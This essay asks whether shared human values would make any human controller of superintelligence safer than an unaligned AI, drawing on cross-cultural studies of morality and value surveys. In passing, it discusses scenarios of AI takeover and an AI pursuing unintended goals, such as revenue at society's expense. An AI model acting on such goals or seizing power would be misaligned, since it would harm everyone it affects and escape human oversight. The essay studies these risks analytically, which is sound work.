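# Do shared human values make any human controller of superintelligence safe enough to trust?

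## Why would shared values make any human controller preferable to an unaligned AI?

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect such a handover and in many cases favour it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The news site Axios stood by Mills's report.

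Keeping humans in charge of a superintelligence leaves open whose instructions it follows. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. Its controller is the person or small group whose instructions it follows, perhaps a company executive or a head of state. Every ruler so far has needed workers, soldiers or voters to stay in power, but this controller would not. In discussions of AI risk, the usual alternative to a human controller is an unaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its makers or users intended. Such an AI could pursue its goals capably without hating anyone or malfunctioning in the ordinary sense.

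Some people find the choice between these two easy. Under Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay in which Tom Davidson compares the human and the AI most likely to seize power, one reader gave the intuition in a line. Almost no competent human has human extinction as a goal, this reader wrote in the essay's discussion on the forum LessWrong, whereas an AI that takes over has unpredictable goals. (Another reader replied that no human has ever held that much power, so nobody has good evidence about what one would do with it.) Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

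1. All societies share some moral values, chiefly care, fairness and reciprocity. Call these the common core.
2. Any person who gained control of a superintelligence would hold those values.
3. That person would act on them.
4. An unaligned AI need not hold any of them.
5. So human control has a higher floor, the floor being the worst outcome that a controller's values would still allow.

Premise 4 is the most familiar premise to people who work on AI risk. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarises the standard grounds for it. Nobody knows how to give a powerful AI a specific goal, and it is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later. An AI with the sole aim of maximising a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Value may also be "fragile", meaning that an entity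 with values merely similar to ours would create a future worth almost nothing. Premise 4 is only a claim about what could happen, however. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up a good deal of human morality.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. One problem is that people may apply their values only to some others. A ruler who adores his children, repays every favour and divides the spoils evenly among his officers is acting on care, fairness and reciprocity, yet the rest of the world may get nothing from it. Another problem is that humans have spite as well as care, while an AI that lacks care may equally lack spite. The common core of values can guarantee a minimum standard of treatment only if no stronger motive in the same person opposes it.

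### Every society, the average person, every controller

Premise 1 is about societies and premise 2 is about individuals, but the word "universal" can easily refer to either. Anthropologists apply it to societies. The LessWrong entry *Human universal* defines a human universal as a trait found in every culture anyone has studied, and credits the anthropologist Donald Brown with a list of over a hundred, including storytelling, promises and marriage rituals. Promising stays on the list even if a man has never kept a promise, because his society still has the practice.

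"Shared" can also describe what the average person values. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd makes a heavily hedged case for a single human controller of artificial superintelligence (ASI). He writes that the "vast majority" of people place some value on human life and feel some empathy for others. But the argument for trusting *any* controller depends on the far stronger claim that everyone who might end up in control has these values.

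A value can be present in every society and still be missing in the person who gains power, as an invented example shows. Five villages have a hundred adults each, and every village teaches that nobody may let a neighbour starve. In each village, 97 adults care about the rule, and the other three are indifferent to it but obey while people are watching. An anthropologist would record the rule in all five villages, and a survey would find that the average villager holds it firmly. Now suppose one adult gets sole control of a village's granary. If the villagers drew lots, the chance of an indifferent person getting control would be 3 percent. If control went to someone who sought it, and each indifferent adult were four times as likely as each of the others to seek it, the chance would be about 11 percent (12 in 109). The anthropologist's record and the survey results would be the same in both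 cases.

Herd estimates that under 1 percent of humanity, maybe much less, is sadistic toward most sentient beings. He adds that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. He makes both points in the comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate between him and a writer who thinks rule by a few would probably be terrible. In the longer essay, he puts the chance that someone is truly horrible at 1 to 10 percent for the individuals most likely to gain control. He admits that his uncertainty is large, and I would not rely on the exact figures.

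### The psychological unity of humankind

Evolutionary biology offers an argument for extending the claim of shared values from most people to nearly everyone. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) worked it out in detail in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) later wrote the popular version, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*.

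The argument starts from complex adaptations, such as an eye or the brain circuits behind an emotion, which depend on many genes working together. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes in every generation. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and each occurs independently in one person in ten. The chance that any one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The complete adaptation would almost never appear, so natural selection could rarely favour it.

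Evolution therefore builds machinery that depends on many genes one piece at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once nearly every member of the species has A, gene B, which is useful only alongside A, can spread too. By the time dozens of genes support the machinery, the whole species has some version of it. In Yudkowsky's example, one bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He allows for two exceptions, since a single mutation can disable the machinery, and males and females can differ where selection pushes them in opposite directions.

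Tooby and Cosmides add evidence that no human population has a fundamentally different psychology from the rest. In the genetic studies they cite, 85 percent of human genetic variation lies within groups, 8 percent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and only 7 percent between "races". On average, two Swiss neighbours differ genetically about 12 times as much as the average Swiss genotype differs from the average Peruvian one.

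This argument is attractive because it gives a reason to treat human and AI controllers differently. A tyrant has the same basic emotional makeup as his subjects because they all inherited it through human evolution, which an AI did not go through. Engineers can change many parts of a design at once, which evolution almost never does, and Yudkowsky confirmed in reply to a reader that the principle does not hold for human artifacts. So the biology gives no reason to expect human emotions in a machine.

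Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) applies the idea to morality. Two people who quarrel about abortion usually share enough that better facts and arguments might bring them together. A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, has no common ground with anyone. Yudkowsky suggests that even a psychopath shares the human frame if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured the condition. But he concedes that some psychopaths perhaps could not be persuaded to take it. This concession matters little for a theory of moral disagreement, but it seriously weakens a claim about every possible controller, since one such person would be a counterexample.

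The theory also explicitly allows the strength of motives to vary between people. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that all humans have a complex mechanism regulating aggression, but that genes affect the threshold for triggering it, so some people have a "shorter fuse" than others. If care works the same way, everybody could have the mechanism for it, but it could be very weak in some people. Aggression is also as much a part of the shared design as affection, so a proof that all humans have the same motives would also prove that they share the ugly ones.

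Readers of Yudkowsky's post also pointed out that natural selection can keep a minority type in a population if the type does well only while it is rare, as a cheat might among honest people. Tooby and Cosmides accept that this can maintain rival strategies, but they doubt that whole suites of genes could code for them, because reproduction would break the suites up. They cannot rule out a single gene that works as a switch. Their argument makes a distinct type of born tyrant unlikely, but it does not rule out individuals who are very aggressive and care very little about others.

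Upbringing also affects what people come to value. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology, the mechanisms everyone inherits, from manifest psychology, what a person actually comes to feel and do. The same mechanisms produce different results in different circumstances. In their example, diet can turn a female ant into a worker or a queen, although no diet will turn her into a dog. People who share a capacity for loyalty might likewise be loyal to a family, a church or a master race, and people who share a sense of disgust might feel it toward rotten meat or toward their neighbors. Since manifest psychology depends on circumstances and nobody has ever commanded a superintelligence, the inherited mechanisms alone are not enough to predict how a person would behave with one.

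One of Yudkowsky's commenters wrote that humans are virtually alike compared with the range of possible minds, yet vary enormously from a human perspective. The difference between a kind ruler and a murderous one may be tiny relative to that range, but it matters a great deal to their subjects.

### A good average and a bad worst case

So the biological evidence supports a claim about nearly everyone. Whether that is enough depends on whether the goal is a good average outcome or a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be.

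Herd's argument is mainly about the average person. He thinks people have more goodwill than ill will toward others, and that with a superintelligence, generosity requires almost no sacrifice. A controller who wanted people to be well even slightly more than he wanted them to suffer could therefore have the superintelligence improve their lives. A critic in the debate's comments accused Herd of the typical mind fallacy, the mistake of assuming that other minds are like one's own. The critic wrote that most people do not care much about having correct and coherent values, and might never reach better ones through reflection. Herd replied that they would not need to, because ordinary values would be good enough when applied with great power and intelligence. This answers the objection for typical people but not for unusual ones, and Herd acknowledges that a sadist might be the one who gets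 control.

As a made-up example, suppose human extinction is worth 0, a wonderful future 100, and a world of permanent torture −100. If a human controller has a 95 percent chance of producing a future worth 80 and a 5 percent chance of producing permanent torture, the average is 76 minus 5, or 71. If an unaligned AI would certainly kill everyone and do nothing worse, its average is 0. The human is far better on average, but the human's worst possible outcome is much worse, at −100 against 0. Under different assumptions about the AI, its worst outcome may be the worse of the two, but we can't determine that by comparing averages.

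One commenter on Davidson's essay said the relevant comparison is between the average world under human control and the average world under AI control. That comparison is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on making AI obedient at all. But the claim that *any* human would be safe enough to trust must hold even in the worst case, and Herd does not go that far. He expects good or very good results 90 to 99 percent of the time and calls a lone human ruler at most the best of bad options.

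### Where the evidence bears on the argument

Premise 1 is the easiest to check. It depends on which moral rules appear in every society, what people in different countries say they value most, and whether they will give up money to be fair. Surveys and experiments on these questions mostly describe groups and averages, so they can make premise 2 likely for a typical controller but can't establish it for every controller.

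How much protection shared values offer depends on whom they cover, so it matters how people treat outsiders, animals and digital minds (computer systems that may have experiences or interests of their own). Premise 3, which concerns conduct, would be weakened if people dropped their stated values once nothing constrained them, or if people with ordinary values readily took part in atrocities. A ruler might also act on sincere moral convictions and still do terrible things in the name of loyalty, authority or purity. Herd, by contrast, hopes that a ruler free of want and danger would grow kinder.

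Premise 4 and the conclusion depend on a comparison between a human controller and an unaligned AI. Values that agree in ordinary life might diverge when a superintelligence acts on them, in which case a human controller's good intentions would guarantee less than they seem to. The comparison also has to assume the worst plausible human controller.

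## Which moral rules are found in every society studied?

Donald Brown's list of human universals includes several moral notions, such as reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. If the list is right, premise 1 is largely true, since the list includes reciprocity, and generosity and empathy are close to care. But *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) points out that Brown's 1991 book gives no data for these claims, so they are hypotheses, not evidence. Philosophers had disagreed for centuries about whether any moral rules are universal. John Locke thought that almost every moral principle was scorned by whole societies somewhere, while David Hume thought people esteemed the same virtues everywhere. As late as 2007, the philosopher Jesse Prinz concluded that nobody had yet identified a substantive universal moral rule.

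### Morality as a set of solutions

Curry and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by testing a theory called morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules are inherited or invented solutions to the recurring problems of living together. It draws these problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. Rules for cooperating are useful in non-zero-sum games, where both sides can gain, but not in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

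Three of the seven problems in the theory are about working together. Relatives share genes, so natural selection favours helping them when the help does those genes more good than harm. The theory derives family duties from this. It derives group loyalty from the fact that people who coordinate can achieve things that none of them could alone. When people exchange favours over time, some cheat by taking and never giving. One remedy is reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you and punishing those who have not, and so includes revenge.

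The other four are about conflict. Two people who want the same food can fight over it, but even the winner may get hurt. They both do better if each shows how strong he is and the weaker one backs down. The theory counts this as cooperation and derives two values from it, bravery in showing strength and respect for superiors in backing down. The two can also divide the food (fairness) or leave it with whoever had it first (property). The theory predicts that people in every culture will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good.

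### The test in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues looked for counterexamples in the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed accounts of how people live. They used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six world regions. The sample's designers wanted to limit the effect of neighbouring peoples copying one another, since societies that do so are not fully independent cases. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed there for more than a year. Using index headings and keyword searches, Curry and colleagues found 3,460 paragraphs about morality in 603 sources, the oldest from 1704.

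Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two thought relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. They found 962 moral judgements, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer wrote that they considered it admirable to steal openly, because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk present respect for property as good.

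| Value | Examples of what the coders counted | Societies with evidence (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Caring for a frail relative; avenging a relative's death | 47 (78%) |
| Group loyalty | Working in a team; going to war to defend the group | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocity | Paying a debt; seeking revenge for an injury | 43 (72%) |
| Bravery | Bearing pain; courage in battle | 32 (53%) |
| Respect for superiors | Obeying those higher in a hierarchy | 35 (58%) |
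| Fairness | Compromising; dividing spoils impartially | 9 (15%) |
| Property | Not stealing; not trespassing | 54 (90%) |

The figure of 961 in 962 refers to judgements found in texts, not societies or people. None of the seven values was found in all 60 societies, so none strictly counts as universal, and the average number found per society was 4.4. The sample does support a weaker claim, that in no society did people on the whole regard any of the seven as bad. The paper therefore calls them "plausible candidates" for universal rules. Curry went further in public, saying that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code" (World Economic Forum, 2019).

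The word "everyone" takes the argument from premise 1 to premise 2, and ethnographies cannot support that step. In a comment on the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has special moral weight, and anarchists who would reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers, perhaps at the tail ends of a normal distribution of moral beliefs. That is a fair defence of a theory about humanity as a whole, but a controller of superintelligence could be one of those outliers.

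Some of the gaps in the table probably reflect gaps in the records. The researchers found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), so fuller records would likely have raised the counts. A narrow definition also lowered the count for fairness, since the coders counted it only where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. The third coder had at first included sharing of every kind, and initial agreement on this value was poor (0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The ethnographies often praise sharing, but it was often impossible to tell whether people were sharing with relatives, with friends or with anybody at all. How widely a future ruler would share is what we would most want to know.

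The lack of counterexamples is also weaker evidence when the count is small. Suppose that one society in ten condemned a given value. A random sample of nine societies would have a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of including none of them, while a sample of 54 would have about a 0.3 percent chance (0.9⁵⁴). So the sample gives good reason to think that few societies condemn respect for property, but much less reason to think that few condemn fairness.

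The results may also reflect what ethnographers found striking and how the coders read their accounts. The archive's definition of "ethics" gives loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of virtues, and cowardice and neglect of kin as examples of breaches, so passages on those subjects were likely to enter the sample. Under the coding instructions, the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. But the word "loyalty" already implies some approval by the writer, and another writer might call the same conduct nepotism.

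Curry and colleagues answer part of this. Their coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval, but one coder never saw approval where another saw disapproval. They also say that they would have noticed any society that was openly indifferent to one of the behaviours, and saw none. They are therefore unlikely to have mistaken a society's disapproval of a behaviour for approval.

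The authors concede that they could not measure how strongly people held the values, or which value wins when two conflict. Their impression was that societies rank the seven differently. Family came before the group in some places and after it in others. Revenge was an overwhelming duty in one society, but in another it mattered less than keeping the peace. A ruler deciding what to do with a defeated rival's children would face this kind of conflict, and a list of shared values would not settle it.

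### Counting words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 196 more societies by using a program to count words. They compiled a list of words and phrases for each of the seven values and another for each opposite vice. The fairness list included "split the difference", and the deference list included "fealty". They and five colleagues suggested the first terms. They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words, and removed errors where WordNet had used the wrong sense of a word. For each of 9,653 paragraphs labelled as being about ethics, the program calculated what percentage of the words came from each list.

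The regions of the world differed only slightly. Words for heroism, which now covered generosity as well as bravery, varied the most, from 0.27 percent of the text on North American societies to 0.91 percent of the text on European ones. Even for heroism, region accounted for less than 6 percent of the variation between paragraphs. Whether a people lived by hunting, herding or farming made even less difference.

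Alfano and colleagues tested the program on 2,436 paragraphs that humans had already coded. It was right about 80 percent of the time, but for family values, a program that never flagged anything would have been right 94 percent of the time, because human coders had found those values in only 138 paragraphs. The program caught 110 of the 138 but also flagged 469 others by mistake. It detected fairness in 58 percent of the original 60 societies, while human coders had found it in 15 percent.

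The researchers acknowledge the overcounting but reply that word frequencies were nearly the same in the first 60 societies and the new ones, so the error and the true prevalence of each value are probably similar in both. That is reasonable, but it makes the larger study mainly evidence that the other ethnographies resemble the first 60. The program also gives a passage the same score whether it praises or condemns helping one's family. Alfano and colleagues doubt that this matters much, given how rarely the human coders found disapproval. The 256-society study therefore depends on the 60-society one for the claim that people *approve* of the seven values.

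The passages that the researchers read themselves are more informative than the totals. The !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting, and their heroes are healers. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo have a strict duty to repay every debt, while another said that they recognise no moral obligation to return a favour. Several peoples admire certain thieves. A Bedouin could be proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and on Wogeo, in Oceania, families laughed when their boys raided another village's gardens.

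Alfano and colleagues think cases like these show one of the seven values overriding another, as when people admire a thief's courage more than they mind the theft. This explanation fits the cattle thieves well but the !Kung less well. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can explain almost any contempt for one value as respect for another. Bloom had said of the earlier study that he could not tell what would falsify it. The victims of the Bedouin and Wogeo thefts were outsiders, which fits the report in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* that people condemn wrongs less when they happen elsewhere.

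### Care is not one of the seven

The common core starts with care, but morality-as-cooperation has no separate category for it. Curry and colleagues consider the word too vague, since helping a child, an ally and a stranger have different evolutionary origins. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews a rival account, moral foundations theory, which does include care. Bloom thought that leaving care out of morality-as-cooperation was a serious omission. He wrote that if you walk up to someone in any community on Earth and punch them in the face, you will have a lot to answer for. Even the youngest babies that psychologists can test seem to disapprove of physical attacks.

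The authors replied that harm as such is not a basic moral violation. They think an unprovoked attack is wrong because it is uncooperative. They consider harm good when it serves cooperation, as in punishment or self-defence, and morally neutral in some purely competitive settings, including some conflicts between groups. If they are right, their list of candidate universals contains no general rule against hurting people. If Bloom is right, such a rule exists, but the 60-society study did not look for it. Either way, the care that the study documents is for relatives and members of one's own group.

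The seven may leave out other things too. Bloom mentioned the treatment of the dead and the rules about sex that every culture has. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added India's ban on killing cows, which by their account has left both people and cattle starving. Curry and colleagues suggest that people may protect cows because they regard them as family or as a sign of group identity, and that sexual morality may be a form of cooperation. They grant that nobody has tested most of this. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) starts instead from old lists of acts that people expected the gods to punish, because its researchers doubted that existing theories cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies.

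The list may be missing universal values that could make human control look better, such as an aversion to cruelty, or worse, such as a readiness to punish people who have harmed nobody.

### Who deserves the blame

Societies that share a rule can still disagree about whom to punish for breaking it. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine. Participants heard stories in which a man hits someone, poisons a well, takes another person's bag or eats forbidden food. In some versions he acts on purpose or has a motive, while in others he acts by accident or has a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment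 he deserved and what it would do to his reputation.

Overall, the odds of a rating one point harsher were about five times as high when the act was intentional. The effect was much larger for theft (20 times) than for eating forbidden food (1.5 times). Intent mattered most in the two Western places and had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In some societies, people judged a man who poisoned a well by mistake to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as one who did it deliberately.

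Barrett later argued, with Saxe, against concluding that some cultures ignore what goes on in people's minds. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), they note that every society in the experiment accepted some excuses, including self-defence. They think that the situation matters more than the culture. People who depend on scarce water, for instance, may regard putting anything into a shared well as reckless, whatever the person doing it believed. Research in Madagascar supports this view. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people there expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, yet the same people understand how intention bears on other wrongs. American law can also hold a company liable for an injury that nobody in the company intended or foresaw.

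People in every society can probably tell an accident from a crime, but they differ in when they apply the distinction. Barrett and Saxe cite a survey of ethnographies in which 45 of the 71 societies with usable information had some form of collective guilt, where a family or group answers for what one member did. They stress that such rules usually cover special cases such as killings. Still, a controller who sincerely wanted wrongdoers punished could think it just to punish a whole clan or country.

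### Values a tyrant could share

Several of the seven values can be harsh. Older surveys that Curry and colleagues cite found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and that 90 of 168 regarded vengeance by a kin group as legitimate. The coders' definition of respect for property required people not to steal "from your group at least". Societies also differed in what a person could own, which could include other people. In replying to their critics, Curry and colleagues suggest that the theory could help explain honour killings, and why some societies have treated rape as a form of theft. They are explaining these customs, not defending them, and a theory of morality should cover its uglier parts. But anyone who relies on universal morality as a safeguard has to accept those parts too.

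Respect for superiors is unlikely to restrain a ruler, because it is mostly a duty for other people to obey him. The coders found it in 35 societies and fairness in nine. The narrow definition of fairness may explain most of that gap, but a controller who demanded submission could still appeal to a value at least as well documented as any his subjects could cite against him.

Fairness may protect people less than it seems to. In the game theory behind morality-as-cooperation, one solution to a dispute is to divide the goods in proportion to each side's bargaining power, so the shares are equal only if the sides are equally strong. The controller of a superintelligence would have nearly all the power, so dividing goods this way would leave everyone else almost nothing. People's sense of fairness may well be more generous than the logic that produced it, but it is also flexible. Smith and Kurzban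 describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split fairer.

The economist Herbert Gintis, another commentator on the paper, argues that human leaders had to share because early humans acquired lethal weapons, which let any man kill any other, if necessary in his sleep. Leaders could no longer secure their rule by brute strength, and groups kept them weak, so they had to persuade people instead of dominating them. He thinks this arrangement, together with shared child-rearing and hunting, led people to internalise norms of fairness. If he is right, those norms developed among people who could kill a leader who took too much, and a controller protected by a superintelligence would not have that reason to follow them.

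## What do surveys show that people value most, and where do countries differ?

Ethnographies show which rules a society has, but Curry and colleagues could not tell from them how strongly people held each value, or which took priority when two conflicted. Surveys can ask people directly. The predominant theory in this field, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, defines a value as a goal that someone finds desirable across situations and treats as a guiding principle in life. Respondents rate dozens of values, so their answers show which ones matter most to them as well as which they approve of.

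### Ten values in a circle

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) distinguished ten types of value by the goal behind each. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) explain that these types come from three needs of every human group: to meet its members' biological needs, to coordinate their dealings with one another, and to survive as a group. To check for gaps, Schwartz invited researchers in 18 countries to add values that mattered in their culture. Answers about the added values correlated with answers about the existing types, so he found no missing motive.

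The ten types form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, because pursuing one tends to get in the way of the other. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) describes two main oppositions. In the first, benevolence and universalism, which concern other people's welfare, lie opposite power and achievement. For instance, a manager who takes the credit for a colleague's work gains status and success but is disloyal and dishonest. The second opposition is between self-direction and stimulation on one side and security, conformity and tradition on the other.

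The older of Schwartz's two main questionnaires lists 56 or 57 values, such as "wealth" and "social justice", each with a short explanation. People rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the newer one, people read descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much each person is like them.

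### Nearly the same ranking everywhere

Schwartz and Bardi used the older questionnaire to compare 63 nations. Their most important data came from 13 national samples that were representative or nearly so. They checked the results against responses from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. Because people in some nations rate everything higher, Schwartz and Bardi adjusted each sample's ratings to average about 4. The figures therefore show which values people put above others, but not whether one nation values everything more than another.

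| Value | Goal | National samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is often in contact with | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and of nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
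| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets. Most nations were also close to the average pattern. When Schwartz and Bardi compared each national sample's ratings with the average of the others, the typical correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match.

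The main exceptions were the black African samples and students in Fiji and the Philippines, who put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the African respondents grew up in large households, with more than ten people on average, where life would be chaotic unless everyone followed the rules. Some of the 13 samples labeled "nearly representative" also covered only narrow groups, such as factory workers in Shanghai, employed men in the Netherlands, and employed whites in a single South African town.

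The ranking supports premise 1, since people in very different countries put kindness above dominance. Schwartz and Bardi's explanation also gives some support to premise 3. They think families and other groups teach benevolence early and often because these groups would fall apart without cooperation, and discourage the pursuit of power because it often harms or exploits others. On their account, people internalise benevolence so thoroughly that it guides them even without the threat of punishment. Ratings alone can't confirm this, because people may not act on the values they report.

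The definition of benevolence, however, covers only people with whom one is in frequent contact, and a controller of superintelligence could be in frequent contact with just a tiny fraction of humanity. Universalism, the value that would protect everyone else, ranks high on average but came only seventh among American students, behind success and pleasure. Schwartz and Bardi note that concern for all people may even threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict with another group.

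Valuing power doesn't rule out benevolence either, so a ruler could value power and still care about his friends. In one set of survey answers, people who rated power highly tended to rate universalism lower (a correlation of −0.20) but benevolence slightly higher (0.09).

### Neighbours differ more than nations

The correlation of 0.92 compares national averages, and averaging removes the differences between individuals. Two countries can have identical averages even if the people in each disagree about almost everything. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, therefore asked how much values vary between countries and how far people within a country share them. They used three sets of data:

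- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries, taken from the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981

They found more agreement than disagreement between countries. Only conformity looked like a value that a national culture might instil in its members. Hanel and colleagues report that, on average, a person's country explained only 2 to 12 percent of the variation in values between individuals. The rest was variation among people in the same country, although some of it must be noise, since the same person might tick 5 one day and 6 the next. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a survey in 12 European countries during the coronavirus pandemic, found a similar pattern. *Personality traits across countries* found that country also explained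 little of the variation in personality, 1.8 percent on average.

When one person rules, variation within a country matters more than variation between countries. Suppose that people's scores for concern about others have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 points, and that country explains 10 percent of the variance. The standard deviation is then about 3 points (√10) for country averages and about 9.5 points (√90) for individuals around their own country's average. So who rules matters about three times as much as which country the ruler comes from. A single controller's quirks would become policy, but if 100 randomly chosen citizens of one country ruled together and followed their average view, most of their quirks would cancel out, and the standard deviation of that view around the country's average would be under 1 point.

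A person's country, religion, age, income, education or sex is a poor guide to their values. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) measured how far the answers of different groups overlap, using 86,272 people in 60 countries and 22 measures of values, moral attitudes, trust and politics. The average overlap was 84 percent between two countries, about 90 percent between two religious denominations, 96 percent between two age, income or education groups, and 97 percent between men and women. The paper presents this as a corrective to prejudice, and it is a good one, but it also means that nobody could pick a safe controller by nationality, sex or schooling. High overlap doesn't make individuals safe either, because two groups could overlap completely and contain the same share of cruel people.

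### Where countries are moving apart

Countries differ sharply on some questions. Hanel and colleagues found the least overlap on sexual and personal morality. On a 10-point scale of how justifiable people find things like abortion and homosexuality, the median score was 1.1 in Pakistan and 7.1 in the Netherlands and Sweden. The most different pair of countries overlapped by only 6 percent. Attitudes to violence such as wife-beating had the next lowest overlap, 28 percent between Rwanda and Sweden, although the average Rwandan still considered such violence more wrong than right.

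Differences of this kind have grown. The World Values Survey asked the same 40 questions in all seven of its rounds between 1981 and 2022. Among the 76 countries that took part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents in total, average answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. The other questions that diverged most were about divorce, suicide and abortion. All seven concern how free individuals should be from the demands of their group.

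Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. More often, only one side moved, with Europe, Oceania and the Americas growing more permissive on these questions while average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Neighbouring countries have become more alike even as the world as a whole has diverged.

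The divergence also appears among the 18 countries that took part at least five times, which suggests that it isn't just a result of the mix of countries changing from round to round. The divergence seems to have slowed. In 33 countries with data for each decade, values were more distinct in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no significant further change in the 2010s. The World Values Survey's eighth round, scheduled for 2024 to 2026, may show whether the slowdown has lasted.

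Wealth seems to affect people's values differently in different countries. Average income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. This difference is relevant to Inglehart's theory that security changes what people value, and therefore to the hope that a ruler who lacked nothing would become kinder.

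These differences are consistent with Schwartz and Bardi's ranking. A Pakistani and a Swede may both put benevolence first and still disagree about whether a gay couple has done anything wrong. But a controller could settle such questions by decree, and the controller's country would be a better guide to their views on these questions than to their broad values. A gay person could be free under one sincere and benevolent controller and punished under another.

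### Forty million decisions about a driverless car

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) studied whom people would save in a car crash, a question that surveys of general values rarely include. Visitors to a website decided whether a driverless car about to crash should swerve or stay on course, which determined who would be saved. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives at stake and the age, sex and social status of the characters. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

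The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, users spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. Nearly half a million people also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed a preference. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, but the preference was stronger among women.

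*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the weaker preferences in order and says that people all over the world shared them. People favoured the law-abiding over lawbreakers, those of high social status over those of low status, those of healthy weight over the overweight, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The last was a slight preference for letting the car continue on its course.

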